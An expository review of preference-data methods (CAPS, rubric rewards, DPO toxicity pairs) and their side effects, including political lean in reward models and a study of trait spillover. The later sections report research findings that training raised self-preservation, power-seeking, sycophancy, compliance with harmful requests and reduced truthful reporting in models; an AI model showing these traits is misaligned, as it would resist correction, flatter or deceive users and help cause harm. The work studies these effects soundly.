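An answer meets the criterion if the criterion judge scores it above 7 and violates it if the score is below 7. The activation test needs at least two answers in each group. It then uses the blind scores to calculate Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size:

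d = (average of answers that meet the criterion − average of answers that violate it) / pooled standard deviation

The prompt passes if d, the difference between the two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, is between 0.5 and 2.0. Suppose the averages are 8 and 7. If the pooled standard deviation is 0.8, d is 1.25 and the prompt passes. If it is 2.5, d is 0.4 and the prompt fails because the difference is too small compared with the noise. If it is 0.4, d is 2.5 and the prompt fails because the difference is too large compared with the noise.

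The upper limit removes contrasts that are too obvious, such as an answer in the wrong language. It also removes contrasts where d is large only because the scoring is coarse. If three answers score 7 and three score 6, the standard deviation within each group is zero and d is infinite, although the groups differ by a single point.

The lower limit lets some irrelevant criteria through. With ten answers in each group, a criterion that had no effect on quality would still produce a d above 0.5 about 14% of the time, assuming independent, normally distributed scores.

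### The attribution ratio in numbers

For each pair from a prompt that passes, let A be the gap in criterion scores and B the gap in blind scores. The attribution ratio is

ratio = A / max(A, B)

CAPS keeps a pair if its ratio is at least 0.6, B is between 1 and 5, and the blind judge scores the chosen answer at least 6. It then ranks the remaining pairs by ratio × B and takes up to five per prompt.

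| Criterion gap A | Overall gap B | Ratio | Ranking score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 3 | Passes |
| 8 | 3 | 1.00 | 3 | Passes |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | Passes |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | – | Fails on the ratio |
| 3 | 6 | 0.50 | – | Fails on the ratio and on the limit for B |

The three passing pairs tie because ratio × B always equals the smaller of the two gaps. Wang, Lu and colleagues intended to rank pairs higher when they had both a clear link to the criterion and a strong overall preference, but a pair with a criterion gap of 8 and an overall gap of 3 ties with one that has gaps of 3 and 4.

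The 0.6 threshold also removes very little. Scores are whole numbers, so the smallest possible criterion gap is 2, between answers scoring 8 and 6. With B capped at 5, the ratio falls clearly below 0.6 only when A is 2 and B is 4 or 5. This may be why changing the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 hardly affected the medical results.

The search uses many judge calls per pair, but it is cheap. Building the medical data took nearly 5.4 million calls and yielded about 2,000 pairs, at an estimated total cost of $1,600 to $1,900, or less than a dollar per pair.

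### Synthetic pairs against HelpSteer3

The main comparison uses *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human preferences covering diverse tasks and languages. Wang, Lu and colleagues tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on 35,000 of its pairs, then tuned separate copies on CAPS pairs for general, medical and legal tasks. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Test | Untuned | HelpSteer3 | CAPS | CAPS pairs |
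|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.26 | 84.47 | 86.32 | 20,000 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 25.67 | 32.33 | 35.00 | 20,000 |
| AlpacaEval (general answers) | 57.00 | 66.51 | 68.59 | 20,000 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 59.00 | 58.96 | 74.53 | 20,000 |
| HealthBench (medical) | 41.53 | 45.19 | 45.30 | 2,000 |
| PLawBench (legal practice) | 41.29 | 44.94 | 47.89 | 6,158 |
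| MSLR (legal reasoning) | 55.58 | 45.03 | 61.62 | 6,158 |

CAPS outperformed HelpSteer3 on all seven tests at both model sizes. Its lead in medicine was negligible, but the gains in creative writing and legal reasoning were large. On the two legal tests, the 14-billion-parameter model gained 4.9 and 5.4 points over its untuned version.

The legal data needed no human preference labels. The criteria were 2,019 provisions from six Chinese statutes. In one pair, a painter owes money through an unregistered studio, and both answers correctly conclude that he must pay. The winning answer cites the rule that applies, while the losing answer relies on a rule for registered companies. The criterion judge scores the two answers 4 points apart, and the blind judge scores them 2 points apart. It seems sensible to give a judge the relevant rule when two fluent answers reach the same conclusion.

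The general results are harder to interpret. An automated method extracted the general criteria from 35,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, so CAPS reused information from the human preferences it outperformed. The CAPS and HelpSteer3 answers also came from different models. Wang, Lu and colleagues describe HelpSteer3 as a practical reference, not a controlled comparison.

CAPS had a much smaller advantage in a closer comparison. With 10,000 CAPS pairs, whose criteria came from only 5,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, the IFBench score was 32.00, compared with 31.33 for 10,000 original human pairs. Using 3,000 CAPS pairs gave the same score as using 5,000 human pairs. The paper calls these gains moderate, which seems fair.

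Each result comes from one training run. IFBench scores differ by multiples of a third of a point, which suggests the test has 300 prompts. CAPS's main lead over HelpSteer3 is therefore only about eight prompts, and the sampling error for a single score of this size is almost 3 points. Consistent results across seven tests are more convincing than any one of these differences, but they don't replace repeated training runs.

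### Taking the pipeline apart

To see which parts of CAPS mattered, the researchers drew pairs from the same pool of answers in different ways and tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on them.

| Pairs used for tuning | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.67 | 41.29 |
| Random pairs | 29.67 | 33.39 |
| Pairs chosen by the blind judge | 31.67 | 42.49 |
| Pairs chosen by the criterion judge | 31.00 | 44.10 |
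| Full CAPS | 35.00 | 47.89 |
| CAPS without ranking | 33.00 | 46.95 |
| CAPS without ranking or ratio threshold | 31.33 | 46.65 |
| CAPS without ranking, ratio threshold or activation test | 28.67 | 46.21 |

Using both judges worked better than using either alone. On PLawBench, most of the gain remained without the ranking, the threshold and the activation test, so good legal criteria may matter more than the filters.

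The IFBench column also shows how much noise to expect. Random pairs raised the score by 4 points. Wang, Lu and colleagues explain the gain by suggesting that a random label can agree with a real difference in instruction-following. However, a random label should disagree just as often. Random pairs also did slightly better than CAPS without its three filters. The differences of about 2 points between versions of CAPS are too small to explain from one run each.

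Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model directly on answers from Qwen3-235B or Gemma-4-31B slightly lowered its IFBench score, so simply imitating stronger models doesn't explain CAPS's gains. However, this comparison changes the training method as well as the data.

### Does the criterion explain the preference?

A ratio of 1 means only that the criterion gap was at least as large as the overall gap, not that the criterion caused the preference. Suppose one answer cites better sources and is also much clearer. The criterion judge gives it a 4-point lead for its sources, while the blind judge ignores the sources and gives it a 3-point lead for clarity. The ratio is 1, even though the sources had no effect on the overall judgement.

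The activation test can't rule this out. It compares the average quality of answers with and without an attribute, which is the naive comparison that RATE was designed to replace. The pool includes models of very different sizes. If the larger ones cite more sources and also write better, answers with sources will get higher blind scores even if the sources don't improve them.

One of the paper's examples has this problem. The prompt is a request for several ways to say "thank you for your help", and the criterion is that the alternatives be varied, accurate, complete and creative. The winner has about twice as many phrases as the loser. The gaps are 4 and 1, so the ratio is 1, but the pair rewards length and quantity along with variety. The criterion also names several attributes, although it is treated as one in CAPS.

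CAPS can't teach a criterion that conflicts with the blind judge's overall quality scores. Suppose the criterion is brevity, and the short answer scores 5 points higher on it than the long one. If the blind judge scores the long answer 2 points higher, CAPS drops the pair. If the judge usually scores longer answers higher, the whole prompt fails the activation test. A developer would need these conflicting pairs to separate two correlated attributes, but CAPS discards them because it is designed to find criteria that improve answers overall.

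DeepSeek-V3.2 writes the prompts and acts as both judges, so the two scores may share its biases. The researchers replaced the blind judge with three other models on a sample of 50 pairs. The new attribution ratios had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.84 with the originals, and the top 30% of pairs stayed the same. This suggests that the rankings don't depend heavily on which model is the blind judge, but the sample is small and the criterion judge didn't change. The check also couldn't detect a bias that all these models share.

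Even if every pair isolated its criterion perfectly, the dataset wouldn't be single-attribute data, because the legal set mixes pairs for 2,019 provisions and the policy isn't given the provision each pair is about. The common feature of all the pairs is that the winner is better overall. CAPS may therefore be most useful for finding clean examples of good answers. Its benchmark gains don't show that a developer can use it to change one chosen attribute without changing the others.

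### Scoring the criteria during training

A developer who has written down the criteria can also do without preference pairs. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to check the policy's answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt. CAPS later took its criteria from the medical rubrics built for this paper.

A model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a reference answer to work from. During reinforcement learning, the policy gives 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini judges them. In the explicit version, each criterion has a weight w and gets a check c of 0 or 1:

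reward = Σ(w · c) / Σw

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. With two essential criteria, one important and one optional, an answer that misses only the optional one scores 2.7/3, or 0.90, while an answer that misses only one essential criterion scores 2/3, or 0.67.

In the implicit version, the judge reads the rubric and gives the whole answer one score from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the weighted sum, and on HealthBench it beat judging without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. Criteria that were the same for every prompt did worse, because they missed what each question required.

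In a follow-up on medical prompts, training with an ordinary 1-to-10 judge gave a HealthBench score of 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and adding a rubric based on that answer raised it to 35.9%. Much of the improvement came from the reference answer.

Rubric rewards can handle a conflict that CAPS would discard. In the explicit version, an answer earns credit for brevity even if it loses credit elsewhere, and the developer can change the weights. The judge also scores the policy's current answers, whereas CAPS pairs stay fixed. However, the judge must run throughout training. With 16 answers and an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt, the explicit version needs about 120 checks each time a prompt is used.

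Developers can also combine rubrics with other rewards. In one study covered by the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), using rubric scores together with automatic checks of whether answers were correct worked better than using either alone.

It isn't clear whether the same criteria work better as rewards or as a source of preference pairs. Wang, Lu and colleagues compared CAPS with supervised fine-tuning on the medical data from Gunjal and colleagues, but not with the rubric rewards that the data were made for. The two projects also tuned different models, so comparing their HealthBench scores wouldn't show which use of the criteria is better.

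## Truthfulness and toxicity data tested on untargeted behaviour

Developers usually test preference data on the behaviour it targets, such as whether legal criteria improve legal answers. Off-target effects show up only when someone trains on one kind of data and measures something else. Researchers have done this with truthfulness, toxicity and general preference data. They found an unintended political lean, but also less toxic text in languages that the tuning data didn't contain.

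### A political lean in truthful reward models

Earlier work had found that language models tend to move to the political left during fine-tuning. The preference data behind that shift mixed helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, so any of the three could have caused it. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, isolated truthfulness by training reward models only on pairs of true and false statements. They used four datasets:

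| Dataset | Subject | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | People and things in Wikipedia | Usain Bolt is a person who sprints | Usain Bolt is incapable of competing in sports |
| SciQ | Science | The ozone layer shields the planet from UV rays | It shields the planet from pollution |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models into falsehoods | Saying "Bloody Mary" to a mirror shows your reflection | It summons Bloody Mary |
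| Generated facts | Basic facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini | Orangutans are great apes | Chameleons cannot change colour |

Fulay and colleagues built the reward models from Pythia, a family of open models from 2023, at 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained reward models for all 12 combinations of four datasets and three sizes, five times each on different splits of the data.

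They first removed political content from the training data. To find it, they searched for political keywords suggested by GPT-4 and read the matches. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each other dataset was political, and few of those items had a slant. One possibly slanted item blamed recent global warming on human actions. They also used GPT-3.5 to search 1,000 examples from each dataset and again found little political content.

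For the test, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning position on the same topic. It was instructed to keep their style and length similar. In one pair, the left-leaning position is that public transport should be accessible and affordable, and the right-leaning position is that it should receive as little investment as possible.

Left-leaning statements got the higher average reward in 11 of the 12 cases. These cases share three base models and one set of test statements, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent experiments would be.

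The gap usually grew with model size, but Fulay and colleagues also tuned the models differently, updating all the weights of the smallest model but only small add-on matrices in the other two. They also tested three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data. All three favoured left-leaning statements, and the gap again grew with size, although the models' training data differed too. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in finished language models. It used the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice tool, to compare the models' answers with German parties' positions, and the lean towards left-leaning parties was strongest in larger models.

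Fulay and colleagues used a regression to estimate the gap for each of 15 topics. Their topic coefficients are differences from a main effect, so each number in the table below is the main effect plus the topic's coefficient. A positive number means right-leaning statements got a higher reward.

| Topic | Truthful reward models | Public reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
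| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

The two columns use different reward scales, so the sizes of their gaps aren't comparable. The truthful models favoured the right-leaning side on five of the 15 topics, though some of those gaps are close to zero. The public models did so only on taxation.

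### Where the lean might come from

Political content left in the training data is the least likely cause, since there was little of it before the audit and even less afterwards.

Style is harder to rule out as an explanation. If false statements and right-leaning statements both tended to contain words such as "not", a reward model could learn to give both lower scores. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier that used only single words and sequences of two or three words. When trained on the generated facts, the classifier leaned the same way politically as the reward models, so wording may explain the result for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relation to that of the reward models.

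A word-counting classifier like this can't detect a cue that depends on meaning. Of the ten false FEVER statements printed in the paper, seven deny or restrict something, with words such as "refused", "only" and "incapable", while none of the ten true ones do. In the printed political pairs, at least five of the nine right-leaning statements argue against something, such as energy subsidies or a basic income, while the left-leaning ones nearly all argue for something. The right-leaning statements express opposition with different words from the false FEVER statements ("waste", "discourages"), so the classifier would miss the similarity, but a language model might not.

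A reward model that had learned to penalise denials would lean left on such pairs. It might also lean right on the death penalty, which the left usually opposes. This is speculation based on a few examples, but rewriting both sides of each pair as proposals would be an easy way to test it.

The models may also have learned the association in pretraining. If left-leaning positions often appeared in the same contexts as established facts in Pythia's training text, rewarding the facts could also raise the scores of those positions. Fulay and colleagues suggest that pretraining may explain some of the differences between topics, but they don't test this.

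Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, make the idea more plausible. They compared ten public reward models built on two families of language model, Llama and Gemma. In earlier work, two reward models trained by one developer on the same preference data had scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues traced this kind of difference to the pretrained models. In the instruction-tuned versions, the gap between the two words generally widened with model size, much as the political gap did in Pythia. They measured values such as achievement and friendship, which are quite different from party politics. But if reward models can inherit those values, training several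 base models on the same truthfulness data would be a good way to find out whether the lean comes from the data or from Pythia.

The last possibility is that facts and political positions are correlated. Some political statements make factual claims, and a truthful reward model ought to favour the side with better evidence. This explanation fits the public reward models fairly well, since they leaned furthest left on climate change, but it fits the truthful ones badly. The truthful models leaned furthest left on labour unions, and further left on immigration and LGBTQ+ rights than on climate change, although those disputes depend more on values.

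A reward model's apparent political lean also depends on the test. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models with the answers of American survey respondents. Two of them, UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model, had leaned left in the earlier test. Overall, the seven models were closest to respondents from the American South with less formal education. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews studies of finished language models and reports that most frontier models lean left on polarised topics, though the lean varies by topic.

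None of these newer studies repeats the truthfulness experiment, so the result still comes from only one family of older models. The experiment's own checks narrowed down the possible causes but didn't identify the actual one.

### Building pairs from toxic text

Off-target effects can also be welcome. The best example began with a toxicity dataset that Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, built without human labellers. They used sentences from Wikipedia as prompts and had GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model, continue each one in two ways:

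1. GPT-2's ordinary continuation became the winner.
2. For the loser, they used PPLM, a method that adjusts a model's internal activations as it writes, so that a classifier gives the text a higher score for a chosen attribute. Their classifier scored toxicity and had learned from about 560,000 online comments.

This produced 24,576 pairs. The preferred text in each pair is GPT-2's ordinary output, so the pairs mostly teach a model what to avoid. They may not isolate toxicity perfectly, because PPLM could change the rejected text in other ways, such as making its grammar clumsier.

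Lee and colleagues tuned GPT-2 on the pairs with DPO. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, used the same pairs on four models, three of them newer than GPT-2. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where a lower score means the model predicts ordinary text better. The table shows their perplexities converted from logarithms.

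| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 21.8 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 7.0 | 14.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 100 | 172 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 5.8 | 7.5 |

Toxicity fell by about half or more in every model, but the effect on perplexity varied a lot. It rose by only 7% in GPT-2 and more than doubled in Llama 3.1. This may be because GPT-2 wrote the winning texts, so the pairs may have pushed a stronger model towards weaker writing. A second quality measure, which counts words shared with the real Wikipedia continuation, hardly changed for any of the four models.

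### From English to seventeen languages

The pairs were all in English. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tuned six models on them and tested the models in 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Korean. They sampled 25 continuations for each prompt and counted how often at least one was toxic. For fluency, a separate language model measured the perplexity of the continuations. For diversity, they measured the share of distinct word pairs. These are the results for four of the models:

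| Model | Toxic prompts | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.83 → 0.81 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.78 → 0.66 |

Toxicity fell sharply in all six models. Perplexity rose by 13% to 37%, and diversity dropped noticeably in the Llama and Aya models. A higher learning rate removed more toxicity but made the text less fluent. The larger models improved less, probably because Li, Yong and Bach trained under 2% of their parameters to save computation.

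They also gave BLOOM 7.1B three multilingual tests of knowledge and reasoning in four languages and found almost no loss from tuning. On one of the tests, the untuned model had scored only 27% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had little ability to lose.

Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. mGPT was pretrained on the least text in these languages, and its internal representations of them were less similar to those of English. Li, Yong and Bach measured that similarity by how often they could match a sentence to its English translation using only the model's internal vectors. Across languages, matching accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity.

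Some safety attributes transfer less well. Earlier studies found that training a model in English to refuse malicious instructions had limited effect in other languages, so a developer can't assume that a useful side effect of one attribute will also appear with another.

### What changed inside the models

Each neuron in a model's feed-forward layers adds a vector to the model's internal state, scaled by how active the neuron is. Lee and colleagues found that some of these vectors make insults and swear words more likely. DPO barely changed those vectors, but it made tiny changes throughout the network that shifted the internal state so that the neurons that add them became less active. The model therefore keeps the ability to write toxic text, which may help explain why such tuning is easy to undo.

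Li, Yong and Bach used this account to explain the transfer between languages. They identified 36 toxic neurons out of 196,608 in mGPT. Some promoted related words in several languages at once, and toxic prompts in many languages activated them. Turning these neurons down by hand cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO on English pairs also made the neurons less active in every language.

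Yang and colleagues then measured how much of DPO's effect depends on such neurons. In each untuned model, they set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their activations after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons, of which slightly more than half pushed away from toxicity and the others towards it.

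So sharply reducing the activity of a few neurons can control toxicity, even if DPO mostly works in other ways. The explanation for the language transfer may still hold in a broader form if the many small shifts also act on representations that languages share. Neither study tested this directly.

Yang and colleagues reproduced roughly the whole effect of DPO by copying the changes in every neuron group that had reduced toxicity. This reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. But some success was almost guaranteed, because they selected the groups for reducing toxicity and left out the neurons that increased it.

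### General preferences and five measures of trust

Unlike toxicity pairs, which target one behaviour, general preference data reflect whatever the labellers liked. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) measured how such data affect five aspects of trustworthiness. They tuned three Pythia models and the original Llama 7B on about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers with supervised learning, then trained one copy with reinforcement learning against a reward model and another with DPO.

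| Aspect | What the test counts | Average change | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Highest toxicity among five continuations | Negligible | – |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with 1,152 stereotyped statements | 150% higher (worse) | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Ethics | Wrong actions that the model doesn't call wrong | 31% lower (better) | Both stages |
| Truthfulness | Correct answers on TruthfulQA | 25% lower (worse) | Supervised fine-tuning |
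| Privacy | Private details that the model reveals | 12% higher (worse) | Reinforcement learning or DPO |

These percentages are relative. The 31% improvement in ethics, for example, is a fall in the error rate from 56.8% to about 39%.

The toxicity result makes sense given that 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. The models therefore learned some toxic language by imitating the preferred answers, and training on the comparisons then removed some of it. In Lee and colleagues' dataset, by contrast, every pair was about toxicity.

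Supervised fine-tuning uses only the preferred answers, so most of the damage to truthfulness and most of the increase in stereotyping didn't come from the comparisons. A developer who cleaned up the preference labels but still fine-tuned the model on the same answers might not fix either problem.

The stereotype and ethics results may also have the same cause. Both tests ask for a "Yes" or "No" answer, and on the stereotype test "Yes" is the bad one. The ethics test asks whether each of 983 actions is morally wrong, and all of them are, so "Yes" is always right. A model that said "Yes" more often would do worse on the first test and better on the second, which is what happened. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that helpfulness data made the models more inclined to agree with users, but they use this only to explain the stereotype results. Including morally acceptable actions in the ethics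 test would have shown whether the models had improved at telling right from wrong.

Greater compliance could also explain the privacy result. In that test, the prompt contains somebody's phone number, a statement that it is private, and then a request for the number.

Two newer studies are relevant to the decline in truthfulness. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how closely a model's claims followed the facts it had been given, using Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. Cramér's V fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after RLHF. The model's beliefs, as estimated from multiple-choice questions, changed much less, so RLHF seems to have made the model less likely to report the truth without making its beliefs less accurate. If the same happened in the HH-RLHF models, teaching them more facts wouldn't help much.

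*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reduced the influence of formatting on reward models by adjusting some of their neurons during scoring. Language models aligned with the corrected reward models did better on TruthfulQA than those aligned with ordinary ones in three of four settings. This suggests, tentatively given the one exception, that preference labels can favour style at the expense of truth.

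### Tracing the changes to training examples

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju also tried to identify which comparisons caused the changes. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's loss on a test item would change if one training example counted for more. They divided each example's estimate by the largest one in absolute value, reversed its sign and averaged the results. This contribution score lies between −1 and 1, and a higher score means more of the examples pushed behaviour in the direction it moved.

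Some scores match the measured changes. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the privacy score was 0.040 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.088 for reinforcement learning and 0.124 for DPO, and the later stages caused most of the privacy leakage. The truthfulness scores match less well. The same model scored 0.021 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.025 for DPO, although supervised fine-tuning caused most of the decline in truthfulness across the models. Because the method divides by the largest estimate, a single extreme example can also shrink the average for a whole stage.

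The paper justifies the approximation by saying that the loss functions are convex. The method needs them to be convex in the neural network's weights, but they are convex only in the reward scores. The scores the approximation produces are therefore best read as rough guesses.

The researchers also scored a few examples that they had picked by hand as likely to do harm. In one, a user asks whether blonde people are really dumb, and an answer says that some stereotypes are "well-founded". The scores mostly agreed with the researchers' intuition. The researchers suggest removing such examples from the training data, but they don't report retraining a model without them to test whether the flagged examples caused the changes.

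## Training one trait and measuring twenty-three others

Researchers who tested truthfulness and toxicity data measured only a few side effects of each kind of training. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised one trait at a time in a language model and measured the effect on 23 others. They trained on demonstrations and on a judge's scores, with no preference pairs, so the study tests preference data only indirectly. But one of its methods is close to tuning a policy on a single-attribute reward.

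### The traits and their test questions

The 24 traits range from caring about the user to power-seeking. Each has 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions. For every question, a language model (usually Claude Sonnet 4.6) wrote one answer that expressed the trait strongly and one that expressed it weakly.

Overlapping questions could create false off-target effects. For example, if many questions about cooperation also invited advice on revenge, training on them would teach both. Hunter and colleagues therefore scored every written answer on all the traits. They rewrote or replaced a question if its two answers differed too much on more than one other trait. This rule allows questions whose answers differ too much on exactly one other trait, so a training set could still teach a second trait.

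Some traits tend to move together however a developer raises them. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of measurements that rise and fall together, on 19 of the traits:

| Traits | How they moved |
|---|---|
| Narcissism, claiming superintelligence, risk affinity, power-seeking, sycophancy, claiming sentience, resource acquisition | Together |
| Agreeableness, caring about the user, caring about animals, virtue ethics | Together, and opposite to punitiveness, spitefulness and neuroticism |
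| Honesty-humility, cooperation, deontological (rule-based) ethics | Together |
| Self-preservation, utilitarian ethics | In no clear group |
| Certainty, expected-value reasoning, following procedures, caring about aesthetics, compliance with harmful requests | Left out of the analysis |

The same three groups of traits appeared in all three models and accounted for about half of the variation. The rest was specific to single traits or runs, so a developer who measures one trait from each group would miss much of the variation.

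### Four ways to raise a trait

1. **System prompt.** Instructions placed before the conversation tell the model to show the trait.
2. **Examples.** Eight questions, with answers that show the trait, come before each test question.
3. **Demonstrations.** Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate 50 answers that show the trait. The smaller models saw each answer once, in batches of eight, so their weights changed only six or seven times.
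4. **GRPO.** In this reinforcement learning method, the model writes eight answers to each prompt and a judge, GPT-5.6-luna, scores them on the trait. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. An answer that scores 70 gains if the average is 40 but loses if it is 90.

GRPO with one trait's score is the closest of the four to a single-attribute reward. It uses a written rubric instead of a reward model trained on comparisons, and the published settings don't mention a KL penalty.

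The three models were two chat models, Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion parameters) and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, and the base version of Qwen3.5-9B from before its chat training. The researchers ran 240 combinations of trait, method and model. They dropped 24 because the intended trait had barely changed.

Demonstrations did not raise agreeableness, caring about the user or caring about animals in either chat model, perhaps because both models already scored high on these traits. The study therefore can't show what happens when a developer uses demonstrations to make a chat model kinder.

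### Working out one spillover score

The judge scores each answer from 0 to 100. Hunter and colleagues convert a score s to a logit, which spreads out scores near the ends of the scale:

logit = log((s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s))

The spillover of trait A onto trait B is then

(average logit for B after raising A − average logit for B before) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of B's logits over the test questions, across the starting model and all its versions that used the same method.

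Take the spillover of cooperation onto compliance with harmful requests. The scores below are invented, with three test questions in place of a hundred or more:

| Question | Score before | Logit before | Score after | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −2.85 | 10 | −2.15 |
| 2 | 10 | −2.15 | 40 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 20 | −1.37 | 50 | 0.00 |
| Average | 11.7 | −2.13 | 33.3 | −0.85 |

The average logit rises by 1.27 before rounding. If σ is 1.5, the spillover is 0.85.

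A rise from 5 to 10 adds 0.70 to the logit, while a rise from 50 to 55 adds only 0.20. A spillover of 0.85 could therefore reflect a small change in a rare behaviour or a large change in a common one. The paper gives no raw scores for individual pairs of traits, so its figures don't show how many more harmful requests a model would fulfil. Because σ depends on the method, effect sizes under GRPO and demonstrations are only roughly comparable.

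### How far the other traits moved

Ignoring direction, the other twenty-three traits changed on average by about a quarter as much as the trained trait. The median ratio was 0.27, and it stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and model. Runs that changed the trained trait more also tended to change the others more.

Most of the total change is in the 23 traits that were not trained, even though each moves only about a quarter as much as the target. If training moves the target by 2 units, the others move by about 0.54 each, which adds up to more than 12 units. Some of this is noise, because the measure ignores direction and so counts random variation either way as movement.

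### What demonstrations changed

With demonstrations, the pattern of spillover was similar across models. The effects in one model had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the average effects in the other two, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But all three models learned from the same 50 answers for each trait, so some of the agreement may come from features of those answers.

These are the largest increases in harmful traits that Hunter and colleagues list for training on benign ones. Each figure is an average over the three models, and the effect was positive in all three:

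| Trained trait | Trait that rose | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Risk affinity | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Deontological ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

There are 552 ordered pairs of different traits, and the largest effects measured among so many tend to be overestimates. They are unlikely to all be flukes, because the results agree between models.

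The cooperation result is the most worrying for developers, because they might well want to train that trait. The same training lowered agreeableness and caring about the user by 0.52 each, so the result doesn't seem to come from the model becoming more willing to do whatever users ask.

Spillover from demonstrations was also not very symmetric. The effect of training trait A on trait B correlated at only 0.18 with a forecast based on the effect of training B on A. For example, training honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. A developer who trains a model to be spiteful and sees which useful traits change therefore can't assume that training those traits would change spitefulness correspondingly.

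Forecasts made without testing the model were moderately accurate at best. Claude Opus 5.5 read the trait definitions and test questions and predicted the spillover with a correlation of about 0.35. A forecast based on correlations between personality traits in people reached 0.32, and the models' predictions about themselves reached about 0.24. Telling the model in a system prompt to show the trait, then measuring the others, gave a better forecast, with a correlation of 0.58. This takes much less compute than a training run and seems worth doing first.

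### Drift that any training causes

Some of these side effects may have little to do with the trained trait. Hunter and colleagues define drift as the average change in a trait when developers train the model on other traits. Drift alone predicted the side effects as well as the system prompt did, with a correlation of 0.58.

They also fine-tuned each model on three datasets built in the same way but meant to elicit "nothing in particular". For Qwen3.5-9B, they report these changes:

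| Measured trait | Drift | After neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

In Qwen3.5-9B, training on a trait raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 0.56. Training on cooperation raised it by an average of 0.84 across three models. If the effect was the same in Qwen3.5-9B, only 0.28 of it would be specific to cooperation. The fall of 0.52 in caring about the user is smaller than Qwen3.5-9B's average drift, so it may not be specific to cooperation at all. This comparison is rough because the cooperation effects are averages over three models, while the drift is from one.

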